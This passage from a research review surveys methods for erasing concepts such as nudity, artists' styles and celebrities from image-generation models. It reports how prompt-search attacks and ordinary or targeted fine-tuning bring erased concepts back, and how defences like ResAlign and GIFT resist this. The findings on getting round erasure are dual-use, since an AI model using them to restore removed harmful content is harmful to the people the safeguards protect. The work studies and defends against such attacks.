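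By default, the threshold is the median gradient, so half of the weights remain trainable. This is a broad selection, but the choice of weights still matters. When Fan and colleagues chose them at random while erasing aeroplanes from a small model, the model could generate noise instead of aeroplanes and worse pictures of other things.

SalUn selects weights once, before retraining starts. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) observed in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* that the set of influential weights changes after every update, so their method, TRuST, selects them again each time. The image model generates a picture of the target, and a separate model, CLIP, scores how well the picture matches the text. TRuST computes the gradient of that score for every weight in the query, key and value matrices, then updates only the weights whose gradient is more than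 two standard deviations above the average.

One version of TRuST penalises the number of these weights, and another penalises the sensitivity of the noise prediction to them. Both add a term for the concepts that should be preserved. The second version is easier to justify mathematically, because gradient descent cannot minimise a count, which changes in jumps, without a smooth substitute.

Mansi and colleagues needed 60 to 100 updates, compared with 1,000 for ESD and 1,300 for SalUn. They tested the erasure of nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk, an automated attack that uses full access to the model to search for prompts that bring a concept back. It succeeded in 76% of attempts against ESD and 32% against SalUn. Against the version of TRuST that penalises the count, it succeeded in 1.2% of attempts in the main comparison and 4.9% in a later experiment. The difference between these two results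 suggests that the 1.2% figure is imprecise, though both are far below the rates for ESD and SalUn.

They also tried switching off the selected weights without retraining. Switching off the 23 weights selected for Van Gogh removed his style but damaged unrelated pictures. The model could still draw dogs without the 14 weights selected for "dog". So some of the selected weights also serve other concepts, and drawing a dog depends on many more weights than the method selects at one time.

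### Covering more ways to ask

A model may stop responding to the phrase used in training and still respond to another. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn to address this. At each step, the method searches for a variation of the prompt that brings the concept back, then trains the model on that variation with ESD's formula. A further loss term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. A language model screened these prompts to exclude anything related to the target concept.

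Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of this recipe separately while erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk and the FID score on everyday captions. A lower FID is better.

| Training | Part changed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with attacks | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.5 |
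| ESD with attacks and harmless prompts | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| ESD with attacks and harmless prompts | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

In the U-Net, the harmless prompts restored most of the picture quality but removed most of the added resistance to attack. Training the text encoder instead gave a considerably better balance. Plain ESD in the text encoder had the lowest attack success rate but ruined the pictures, so choosing a method by attack success rate alone would have been a mistake. The final version's resistance also depends on the type of attack. One that optimises embeddings directly, and so isn't limited to real words, succeeded 39% of the time.

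AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so developers can put the edited encoder into related models. Doing so cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a less similar model.

TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, broadens the definition of the target before any attack. A language model writes varied descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step, TICoE takes a random weighted average of their embeddings, so the U-Net also trains on points between the written prompts. It combines this average with a reference picture of the target, generated by an unedited model and processed at three sizes to capture both detail and context. The pictures are meant to help separate the target from things that merely look like it or appear in similar scenes. TICoE also uses ESD's loss.

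In a test on guns, a prompt-search attack succeeded 2% of the time against TICoE and 20% against ESD. Removing the blended prompts from TICoE raised its rate to 38%, and removing the multi-size processing of pictures raised it to 16%, so both parts seem to contribute. But the rate also depended on the number of prompts in the blend. It was 12% with 20 prompts and 22% with 50.

### Newer image models

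Developers of recent image models have largely abandoned the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a model with 12 billion weights, are transformers, the type of network that also underlies language models. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes how these models treat text and picture as sequences of embeddings and learn a straight path from noise to picture instead of predicting the noise. According to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), ESD, UCE and concept ablation do not apply to them directly, because they use an additional text encoder and have no separate cross-attention layers for a developer to edit.

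Researchers have nevertheless adapted all three. *GEM* (2026) tests them on Flux but notes that it is less established which weights to train in that model. It leaves out several other popular methods because they, or their existing code, did not work on the new models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that UCE still suppressed most target objects in Flux but left traces of churches and gas pumps. EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, trains low-rank adapters instead.

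ESD's formula has spread to more kinds of model than its choice of weights has, because it needs only one prediction with the concept's name and one without. *FADE* (2026) uses it for transformers that generate video. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same kind of negative guidance to models that produce a picture token by token. In *Obliviate*'s tests, a larger η generally erased more of the concept but also reduced picture quality, sharply in one of the three models.

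In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace a narrow layer that the new models share, between the text encoder and the network that generates the image. The replacement is trained to imitate the original layer while splitting its activity into many separate features, and they then disable the features that respond to the target concept. On Flux, this beat earlier methods by up to 21 percentage points at removing styles. They argue that the edit is permanent because the replacement becomes part of the model, whereas a user could undo an edit to the text encoder by swapping the encoder. But if the original model is already public, a user could also restore its original layer, so the argument is stronger for a model that has never been released.

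Researchers still usually test new methods on old models. Mansi and colleagues tested TRuST on Stable Diffusion 1.5, partly to compare it with earlier work, and the published tests of TICoE cover versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. The low attack success rates reported for both methods are therefore weak evidence of how either would perform on Flux.

### What the methods optimise

All of these methods reduce an error on prompts or phrases that represent the target, and most also limit the error on prompts or phrases that should keep working. UCE measures the error in keys and values, and MACE measures it partly in the links between words and image patches, but both start from a list of phrases. TRuST can penalise the sensitivity of the weights, but it measures that sensitivity with the target's own prompt. AdvUnlearn and TICoE greatly expand the set of prompts, but their training still depends on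 which prompts it includes.

This kind of error does not show whether a model has lost a concept or only avoids it. If a model that has lost the concept of guns and a model that avoids drawing them make the same predictions on the training prompts, they have the same error, and nothing in the training favours the model that has lost the concept. Training starts from a model that could draw guns well and changes its weights in small steps, so it may easily reach avoidance first.

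## What happens to related images when one concept is erased?

Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how erasing one concept affects a model's other concepts, and both showed considerable damage. Several newer methods cause almost none, according to their designers.

### Six methods and 79 objects

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), which covers 79 everyday objects, such as cups, cars and couches. Each prompt names an object and may add a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three options or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Saha and colleagues generated four images from each prompt, or 20,224 per model, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after erasure.

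They tested ESD, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn, along with two methods not yet covered in this report, RECE and SPM. RECE repeats a UCE-style calculation to target embeddings that still produce the erased concept, and SPM trains very small adapters. Four automated checkers judged whether the object appeared in each picture, and their averages for each method were within three points of one another. The table gives the results from one checker, CLIP, in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test with two objects in the prompt.

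| Model | Erased object and its variants | All other objects | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Even with UCE, which did the least harm, one picture in three lacked an object the model was supposed to keep. SPM was the worst at both erasing and preserving, so a method that erases weakly does not necessarily preserve well.

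The scores in the first column would be lower if the test used only the object's plain name. After "cup" was erased, models edited with four of the methods drew a cup in 8% to 10% of pictures when the prompt had no attributes. Variants are harder to suppress. In one example, every edited model stopped drawing "a bird" but still drew "a red bird". Results also vary widely between objects. RECE has the best average, but its score for teddy bears and their variants was still 73%. Forks, beds and toasters seemed the easiest to erase, but the unedited model scored only 37% to 38% on them, so there was less to remove.

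Erasure did the most harm to the kept objects that were most similar to the target. When four of the methods erased "cup", accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Erasure also harmed objects that shared an attribute with the target. With all the methods, models could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased, or green handbags after "green broccoli" was erased.

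Saha and colleagues found a second failure when they erased a broad class and then requested its members. After they erased "vehicle", prompts naming cars, bicycles or other members of the class still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven classes, this figure stayed above 80% with every method. It was lowest, at 57% to 66%, for kitchenware and for household objects such as books and clocks. A developer could erase the members individually, and Saha and colleagues did find that erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. But this requires many more edits, and the developer has to identify every member.

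The third failure is that an erased object's attributes can move to another object. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with "bench" erased may draw a wooden bird. Maps of the model's cross-attention show that the word "wooden" affects the bird after the bench is erased. The unedited model already put the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of pictures, and erasure raised this to between 52% and 61%. Sizes moved more often than colours or materials. They are also the hardest to judge, because a "large donut" has no exact size, so part of the increase may come from the checkers' judgements.

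Saha and colleagues describe their study as limited to closed-form methods, but ESD, SPM and AdvUnlearn all use training, so the side effects are not unique to closed-form edits. Four of the methods gave nearly the same averages on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but this is little evidence of how they would perform on newer models such as Flux.

### A test built around close neighbours

The objects kept in SEE are mostly unrelated to the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose related concepts. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts linked in four ways: objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers; artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne; members of one family, such as goldfish and guppies; and things people often name together, such as the sun and moon. They dropped concepts that existing models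 drew poorly. For each remaining concept, they wrote more than ten prompts with a language model's help and generated ten images per prompt.

They tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. These are the results for objects that look alike, again as the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested object:

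| Model | Erased object | Its synonyms | Look-alikes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE kept nearly all the look-alikes, but it also left much of the target intact, so a user who typed "kitten" instead of "cat" would often still have got a cat. The other four methods differed widely in how thoroughly they erased the target, yet they did almost the same harm to its look-alikes. A developer choosing among those four could therefore have had stronger erasure with little extra harm to the look-alikes.

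Erasing an artist's style did more damage to related images. Accuracy on similar artists fell from 69% to 61% with UCE and to 23% with Receler. Erasing Degas, for example, visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt.

Erasing a concept can also lower the quality of pictures of related concepts that the model can still produce. On a 100-point scale where higher scores mean fewer visible flaws, pictures of concepts related to cats scored 88 before "cat" was erased and 72 to 75 afterwards. Amara and colleagues saw misplaced body parts in animals and a general loss of sharpness. They also showed pairs of pictures to 11 people from their own institution, who mostly preferred the unedited model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion. The group was small, but its judgements match the automated scores.

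In both benchmarks, erasure harms neighbours, and UCE harms them least. EraseBench reports 64% to 83% accuracy on close look-alikes, while SEE reports 53% to 67% on objects that are mostly unrelated to the target. One would expect SEE's accuracy to be higher, since its own results show less harm at a greater distance from the target. SEE's heavy use of attributes may explain some of the gap, because an edit aimed at "green broccoli" can also damage the word "green". The size of the effect will remain much less certain than its direction until someone runs both tests with identical settings.

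### Why neighbours move together

A single linear layer shows how this can happen. Let the matrix W turn a text vector into an output. The erased phrase has vector e and a neighbour has vector n. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The developer wants to change the output for e by an amount d. The smallest change to W that does this, measured by the sum of squared changes to its entries, is

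ΔW = d eᵀ

Since e has length 1, the output for e changes by exactly d. The neighbour's output changes by

ΔW n = d (eᵀn) = 0.8 d

which is 80% of the full change, although nobody wanted to move it. Some real methods work much like this. Bui and colleagues describe an early one, TIME, which minimises the error on the erased phrase plus a penalty on the change in the weights. As the penalty shrinks, its solution approaches the edit above.

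Now suppose the developer insists that the neighbour's output must not change at all. The edit can then use only the part of e at right angles to n:

u = e − 0.8 n, with length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

The smallest edit that still changes the output for e by d is

ΔW = d uᵀ / 0.36

The edit that leaves the neighbour unchanged has size 0.6 / 0.36, or about 1.67 times that of the first edit. This factor grows as the neighbour gets closer to the erased concept. For a cosine of c, it is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99.

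The larger edit can do more damage to phrases that nobody listed. If an unlisted phrase has a vector of length 1 in the same direction as u, its cosine with the erased phrase is 0.6. The first edit changes its output by 0.6d. The second edit, which protects the neighbour, changes it by 1.67d, which is more than it changes the output for the erased phrase. Other unlisted phrases may change less under the second edit, and neither edit affects a phrase whose vector is at right angles to both e and n.

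The same arithmetic may also explain why members of an erased class survive. The edit depends on the similarity between vectors, not on whether one concept belongs to the other. If "vehicle" and "bicycle" had a cosine of 0.3, redirecting "vehicle" would move the output for "bicycle" by only 30% of the full change, which might not be enough to stop the model from drawing a bicycle.

Protecting more neighbours shrinks the part of e that can be edited without affecting them. If e is a blend of protected phrases, no such part remains and no exact edit exists. UCE and similar methods can still make an edit because they balance the errors on erased and protected phrases, but a long list of close neighbours can then weaken the erasure. Amara and colleagues saw a similar effect when they erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the retain set. Pictures of those relatives improved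 but remained below their original quality, and cats gradually came back. Adding houses, elephants and boats instead did not prevent the damage to cat's relatives.

These numbers are only an illustration, because a real image model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. A better method might find features that separate cats from tigers more cleanly than the text vectors do, but it would take experiments to establish whether any method has done so.

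### Which neighbours do the newer methods preserve?

Designers of newer methods accept much of this diagnosis. *GrOCE* (2025) describes concepts as entangled, with fuzzy boundaries, and criticises earlier methods for treating them in isolation. The designers argue that a method can avoid most of the harm to related images by taking this entanglement into account.

Bui and colleagues claim "near-perfect preservation" for Adaptive Guided Erasure, which searches for a suitable replacement for the erased concept. They erased five object classes at once and tested the model on five others. The correct class was among a classifier's top five guesses for 95.6% of the pictures, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 79.9% for the best competing method. The classifier's first guess was correct for 73.6% of the pictures, down from 78.0% for the original model.

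This is an advantage over the rivals, but few of the ten classes, which include a fish, a parachute, a petrol pump and a French horn, are closely related. In a separate experiment, Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept mostly harms those close to it. After they erased the English springer, the model got worse at other dogs but stayed about as good at most other things. Their main test therefore provides little evidence about closely related concepts, where their own results predict the most harm.

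Bui and colleagues also found two exceptions in the separate experiment, bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes. The original model already drew these unreliably, and it got worse at them whichever concept they erased, including nudity and Taylor Swift. A developer erasing nudity would be unlikely to include oboes on a list of concepts to preserve, because the two seem unrelated.

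UCE's results depend heavily on the test and settings. It preserved neighbours best in SEE and EraseBench, but in Bui and colleagues' comparison it preserved the other classes worst, scoring 49.5% under the five-guess rule. It also erased every target in that comparison, whereas in EraseBench it left 42%. The most likely explanation is that the two teams ran it at very different strengths, so neither result describes UCE in general.

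Testing with everyday captions can make erasure look harmless, as it did for almost all the methods Fuchi and Takagi examined. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses a better test, which checks neighbouring concepts directly. After erasing "gun", its method, TICoE, kept accuracy on phones, cameras and umbrellas at 92% to 96%, within about two points of the original model. After erasing "tench", a freshwater fish, it kept accuracy on dolphins, whales and goldfish at 95% to 98%. A rival method that also uses reference pictures scored only 40% on cameras. But TICoE's designers chose these six neighbours, and an umbrella is a fairly distant neighbour of a gun. They could have tested closer ones, such as a water pistol or a power drill.

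*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the target's neighbours, the concepts whose pictures most resemble the target's, and trains the model to keep them. The paper reports at least 12% better retention than earlier methods, but the same procedure selects the neighbours for both training and testing. A high score shows that the method can protect concepts on its list. It doesn't measure damage to concepts outside the list, which is where the extra damage fell in the linear example.

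In a harder test, Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased one dog breed or flower and checked all the others among 94 breeds and 34 flowers that the original model drew consistently. Their method kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy on the others, while nine earlier methods kept 42% to 82%. Though well short of perfect, these figures are the most convincing among the newer claims because the test covers many real neighbours that the method did not specifically protect.

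When Shi and colleagues erased ten breeds or flowers at once, retention rose, surprisingly, to about 92%. But the erasure was weaker than in most of the tests that erased a single concept, and about a quarter of the pictures of the targets still showed them. The method also checks each prompt for erased concepts and applies only the corresponding edits, so a prompt for an unrelated breed may trigger no edit. This is a sensible way to limit side effects when a company runs the model on its own server, but a person who downloads the model can delete the check.

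*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes its method, CARE, only as a shift towards better preservation. Compared with AdaVD, an earlier method, CARE erased the cartoon dog Snoopy more thoroughly and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu less. When erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again changed the other characters less than AdaVD did, but it left more of Mickey.

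Most of this evidence comes from dogs, cups and cartoon characters, because classifiers recognise them easily. There is much less evidence for the targets that people most want to remove. For sexual content, the important related images include swimwear, medical illustrations and classical sculpture. Bui and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both measured preservation after this kind of erasure with everyday captions, which rarely mention such things. *Beyond Text Prompts* shows pictures of people doing yoga and showering that its model drew after nudity was erased, but a few selected pictures cannot show how often it fails. EraseBench includes explicit concepts, but for these it reports a single score that combines erasure with preservation, so a method could score well by erasing thoroughly while still damaging related images.

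## Do erased image concepts come back when users fine-tune the model?

People fine-tune image models to add a face, a product or a drawing style, usually without knowing what the developer erased. This ordinary fine-tuning is enough to bring the erased concept back with several popular erasure methods. Fine-tuning on pictures of the concept itself can bring it back in a hundred steps or fewer, and most defences proposed so far only delay its return.

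### Fine-tuning on other pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this return "concept resurgence". They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four were ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn. The other three were SDD, which resembles ESD; EraseDiff, which treats erasing and preserving as two nested optimisation problems; and SHS, which, like SalUn, starts by finding the most influential weights. They tried to erase 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and scenes of hate, self-harm, violence or harassment.

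They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on other pictures from the same domain. For the celebrity task, these pictures showed celebrities not on the erased list and were not chosen to undo the erasure. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased celebrity named in the prompt.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
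| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 |

SDD, SHS and SalUn ended between 89% and 97%, although SDD and SalUn had erased the celebrities poorly in the first place. Erased concepts can also return quickly, as when 20 steps of fine-tuning brought back some of the ten celebrities that MACE had erased.

Other celebrities are similar to the erased ones, so these results best describe a user who adds another celebrity. The erased objects also came back after fine-tuning on pictures that mostly showed animals and plants. With ESD, cars, ships and birds appeared in 19% of pictures before fine-tuning and 99% after. With EraseDiff, they rose from 0.2% to 99.5%, but with MACE and UCE they stayed below 5%. Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37% of pictures, but that test used only five prompts. Some fine-tuned models also drew an erased object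 when the prompt named a different one, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane, though on fewer than 1% of prompts.

UCE's result on violent and hateful content is weak evidence of stability, because UCE had removed little of that content in the first place. The test used prompts already known to produce an inappropriate picture at least 70% of the time, and after erasure the rate was still 64.9%. Fine-tuning raised it only to 67.0%, but there was hardly any erasure to undo. The celebrity result is much better evidence, since UCE had erased celebrities almost completely. Unlike a celebrity, violence has no single name, and Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE works well for concepts tied to particular words, such as a person's name.

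A smaller experiment had similar results. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased golf balls and Van Gogh's style, then fine-tuned on up to 500 pictures of other things. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it at least 30% of the time and the pictures also scored high on a separate measure of how well they matched the prompt. After erasure with ESD-u, which changes weights outside the cross-attention layers, golf balls returned after 50 pictures and Van Gogh's style returned later. With ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, golf balls took longer to return and Van Gogh's style did not return. Neither concept returned with Receler. With UCE, Van Gogh's style did not return, but golf balls had never been erased and still appeared 80% of the time before fine-tuning.

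Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference to ESD-u changing the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning changes. If that holds more widely, it is a problem for developers, because Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity.

Erased nudity returns after harmless fine-tuning, as Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned several edited models for 200 steps on each of two benign collections and counted sexual images with NudeNet. The unedited model produced such images for 36.0% of the test prompts. ESD reduced this to 6.8%, but fine-tuning raised it to 16.6% with one collection and 22.1% with the other. AdvUnlearn started at 1.8% and rose to 10.4% and 29.8%. AdvUnlearn trains specifically against prompts that bring the concept back, so resistance to such prompts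 evidently doesn't carry over to changes in the weights.

### Why unrelated pictures can undo an erasure

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, give two reasons why erasure by fine-tuning is easy to reverse. The objective for erasing the target concept often has no stable minimum, so the weights never settle. The term that preserves everything else also keeps the weights close to those of the original model. Further training on ordinary pictures can then move them back. On this account, the term that makes an erasure selective also makes it less durable.

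The linear example from the discussion of neighbours shows how a return can happen without a single picture of the target. There, an erased phrase e and its neighbour n had vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8. An edit that lowers the output for e by d also lowers the output for n by 0.8d. Suppose a user now fine-tunes on the neighbour until its output is correct again. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

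ΔW = 0.8 d nᵀ

and its effect on the erased phrase is

ΔW e = 0.8 d (nᵀe) = 0.64 d

So repairing the neighbour restores 64% of what the developer removed. If the developer had protected the neighbour, its output would already be correct and this fine-tuning would change nothing. This may partly explain why UCE is stable, since it explicitly preserves a list of other phrases. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture instead that UCE is robust because it maps the target directly to a more general concept, such as "a person".

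They also analyse a simplified diffusion model in which one matrix predicts the noise. They assume that the erasure was perfect, so the matrix produces no output at all in the directions that represent the erased concept. They then ask how far fine-tuning must change the matrix in those directions. Up to a constant factor, their answer is

change ≥ √(1 − α) · √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

Here α is the weight of the picture in the noisy input. γ measures how much the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the model's weights overlap with the erased directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the erased directions.

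The bound grows with the square root of the overlap, so even a small overlap matters. Reducing the overlap γ from 0.04 to 0.01 only halves the bound. The denominator describes the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the fine-tuning pictures hardly vary along the erased directions, the loss is nearly flat there and little constrains the weights. With α = 0.9, the denominator is 1 when λ = 1 but only 0.1 when λ = 0, which makes the bound ten times larger.

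Suriyakumar and colleagues' formula supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that any overlap between the fine-tuning and erased directions makes some return inevitable. They define γ by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with the erased ones, so if even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any return. A change in the weights also may not produce a recognisable picture. The analysis is useful mainly because it identifies two things that make a return more likely, and they acknowledge that nobody has extended it to nonlinear models.

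### Fine-tuning on the target

Someone who wants an erased concept back can fine-tune the model on that concept. Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Erased or Dormant?* by applying two kinds of light, targeted fine-tuning to models edited with UCE and ESD. The erased concepts often returned with good visual quality, and they conclude that both methods mostly suppress a concept instead of eliminating it. They argue that an erasure method constrains only a limited set of prompts, so a small change to the weights can make the concept available again.

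If an erased concept returns under targeted fine-tuning, that alone does not prove it was only suppressed. People use the same techniques to teach image models new subjects, such as a user's own dog, so some of what returns could be new learning. A stronger test would compare how quickly the erased model and a model that never had the concept learn it.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, instead compared the erased model with the original. After ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, the model regained it within 100 steps, and fine-tuning it was essentially the same as fine-tuning the original. For sexual content, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which 20 steps of fine-tuning on harmful pictures largely restored the ability to generate it. Recovery in so few steps suggests that most of the ability was still there.

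These findings are compatible with UCE's stability in the celebrity task. UCE changes only how particular words affect the picture and leaves the other layers that help draw a face unchanged. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities does little to reconnect an erased name to the right face, while fine-tuning on pictures of the erased person, with their name in the caption, trains that connection directly. UCE can therefore have a large recovery budget under unrelated fine-tuning and a small one under targeted fine-tuning, even though it has only suppressed the concept.

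### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Ordinary erasure minimises harmful output from the weights as they are now. ResAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, also considers the weights that a later user might reach. It minimises

L(θ) + a · R(θ) + b · [L(θ′) − L(θ)]

where θ stands for the released weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. L falls as the model gets worse at drawing sexual images, R measures how far its predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's, and a and b set the balance. The term in square brackets is the amount of harmful ability that the fine-tuning brings back.

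To reduce this term, the developer has to know how a change in θ would affect θ′. Tracing the effect through every step of fine-tuning takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat θ′ as the point that best fits the fine-tuning data while staying close to θ. For a single weight, if h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and g sets how far fine-tuning may move, raising the starting value by 1 then raises the final value by

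1 / (1 + gh)

The developer has the most influence where the loss is flat, because the starting point persists through fine-tuning there. Where the loss is steep, fine-tuning ends in much the same place wherever it starts. In the full model, the corresponding calculation takes five short iterations, and the whole training takes about an hour on one GPU.

ResAlign reduced the share of test prompts that produced sexual images to 0.1%. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the share rose to 1.9% with one of the two benign collections and 6.9% with the other, well below the figures for ESD and AdvUnlearn. ResAlign's advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts with a different detector, where it reached 5.5% and ESD 8.2% after fine-tuning on the more damaging collection.

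Much of the benefit comes from simulating many kinds of fine-tuning. With no simulation, the rate after fine-tuning on the milder collection was 22.7%. Simulating the same fine-tuning every time reduced it only to 18.3%. Varying the data reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well reduced it to 1.9%. ResAlign also stayed below 1% with four popular ways of personalising a model, two of which had not been simulated. The models still learned the new subjects about as well as the original model did.

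The strongest tests fine-tuned models for 500 steps on benign pictures and, separately, on a mix of benign and sexual pictures. In the first test, ResAlign's rate of harmful output stayed low. In the second, harmful output rose with the share of sexual pictures for every method. Once that share reached 20%, most of the other methods came close to the unedited model, while ResAlign stayed considerably lower. Li and colleagues still doubt that complete resistance to harmful data is possible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new, and diffusion models learn very well from a few examples.

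ResAlign may also be less selective than its scores on everyday captions suggest. It erases by making the model worse at predicting harmful pictures, and Li and colleagues report that this can produce distorted, mosaic-like images even for prompts only related to the target. Developers who want normal pictures can use ESD's loss instead, but this weakens the protection. With ESD's loss, sexual images appeared for 6.1% of prompts before fine-tuning and 8.2% to 11.8% afterwards.

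### Hardening an erasure that already exists

Aladawi and colleagues propose a procedure that needs less compute, takes about six minutes, and starts from an already edited model. They record the network's internal activity while it generates images of concepts similar to the erased one, and find the directions that account for most of that activity. They then train the model for another 100 steps, removing the part of each update that lies along those directions.

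In models edited with ESD-u, this hardening kept the Van Gogh style from reviving, with a peak of 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold. Golf balls still came back, but later. Concepts that look like a golf ball, such as pearls and eggs, gave better protection than other sports balls. With ESD-x, the hardening did not delay the return of golf balls.

The paper states that the method guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The golf ball result contradicts this, and the mathematics doesn't support it, because the projection restricts the developer's own updates but not those of a user who downloads the model and trains it. All of these tests fine-tuned on pictures of other things, so they don't show how much training on golf balls it would take to recover the concept.

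Yuan and colleagues argue that erasure leaves the weights unsettled, so their method trains the model to memorise substitute pictures for the target concept's prompts. This objective has a definite minimum, which lets the weights settle at a new point. The researchers report that the erasure better resists fine-tuning on data that doesn't include the target concept.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has a simpler option. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) proposes keeping the erasure in a separate low-rank adapter, which the company detaches while the customer's training runs and reattaches afterwards, so the training cannot weaken it. This would not protect a model with open weights, because users could leave the adapter off.

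### Making a concept hard to learn

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) "immunises" a model before release by looking for weights from which a chosen concept is difficult to learn. As Abdalla and colleagues describe it, an inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on the harmful concept, while an outer loop changes the starting weights so that this fine-tuning fails. Zheng and Yeh tested the method against three common ways of adapting an image model, including low-rank adaptation.

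Immunisation, unlike erasure, aims to make later training fail. In Abdalla and colleagues' tests, a model immunised with IMMA produced only noise throughout an attempt to teach it Van Gogh's style. But the immunised models also got worse at drawing and learning harmless things, which removes much of the reason for releasing the weights. A developer also has to immunise separately against each adaptation method. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) points out that IMMA's experiments covered one concept at a time, whereas a developer would usually have several to block.

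GIFT, the alternative from Abdalla and colleagues, is designed to do less harm to other concepts. Its inner loop trains on safe pictures to preserve ordinary abilities. Its outer loop makes the model worse at predicting pictures of the harmful concept and pushes the network's internal activity for that concept towards random noise. They add the push towards noise because a model can produce poor pictures of a concept and still hold what it needs to relearn how to produce good ones.

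GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style until about step 600 of fine-tuning, while ESD blocked it until about step 100. After step 600, the GIFT model began to reproduce the training pictures but didn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. Abdalla and colleagues count this as a success because the model had not regained the general ability. However, the attack used a small set of pictures, which a model can easily memorise. A larger set might have restored the style more fully.

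They ran similar tests on ten artists, 26 objects and sexual content. GIFT still produced noisy or failed pictures after up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. On objects, its resistance generally fell between IMMA's and an unprotected model's. Recovering Van Gogh's style takes about six times as many steps with GIFT as with ESD, but those 600 steps are still fewer than the 1,000 that Suriyakumar and colleagues used to represent ordinary fine-tuning. GIFT also blocks only one concept at a time.

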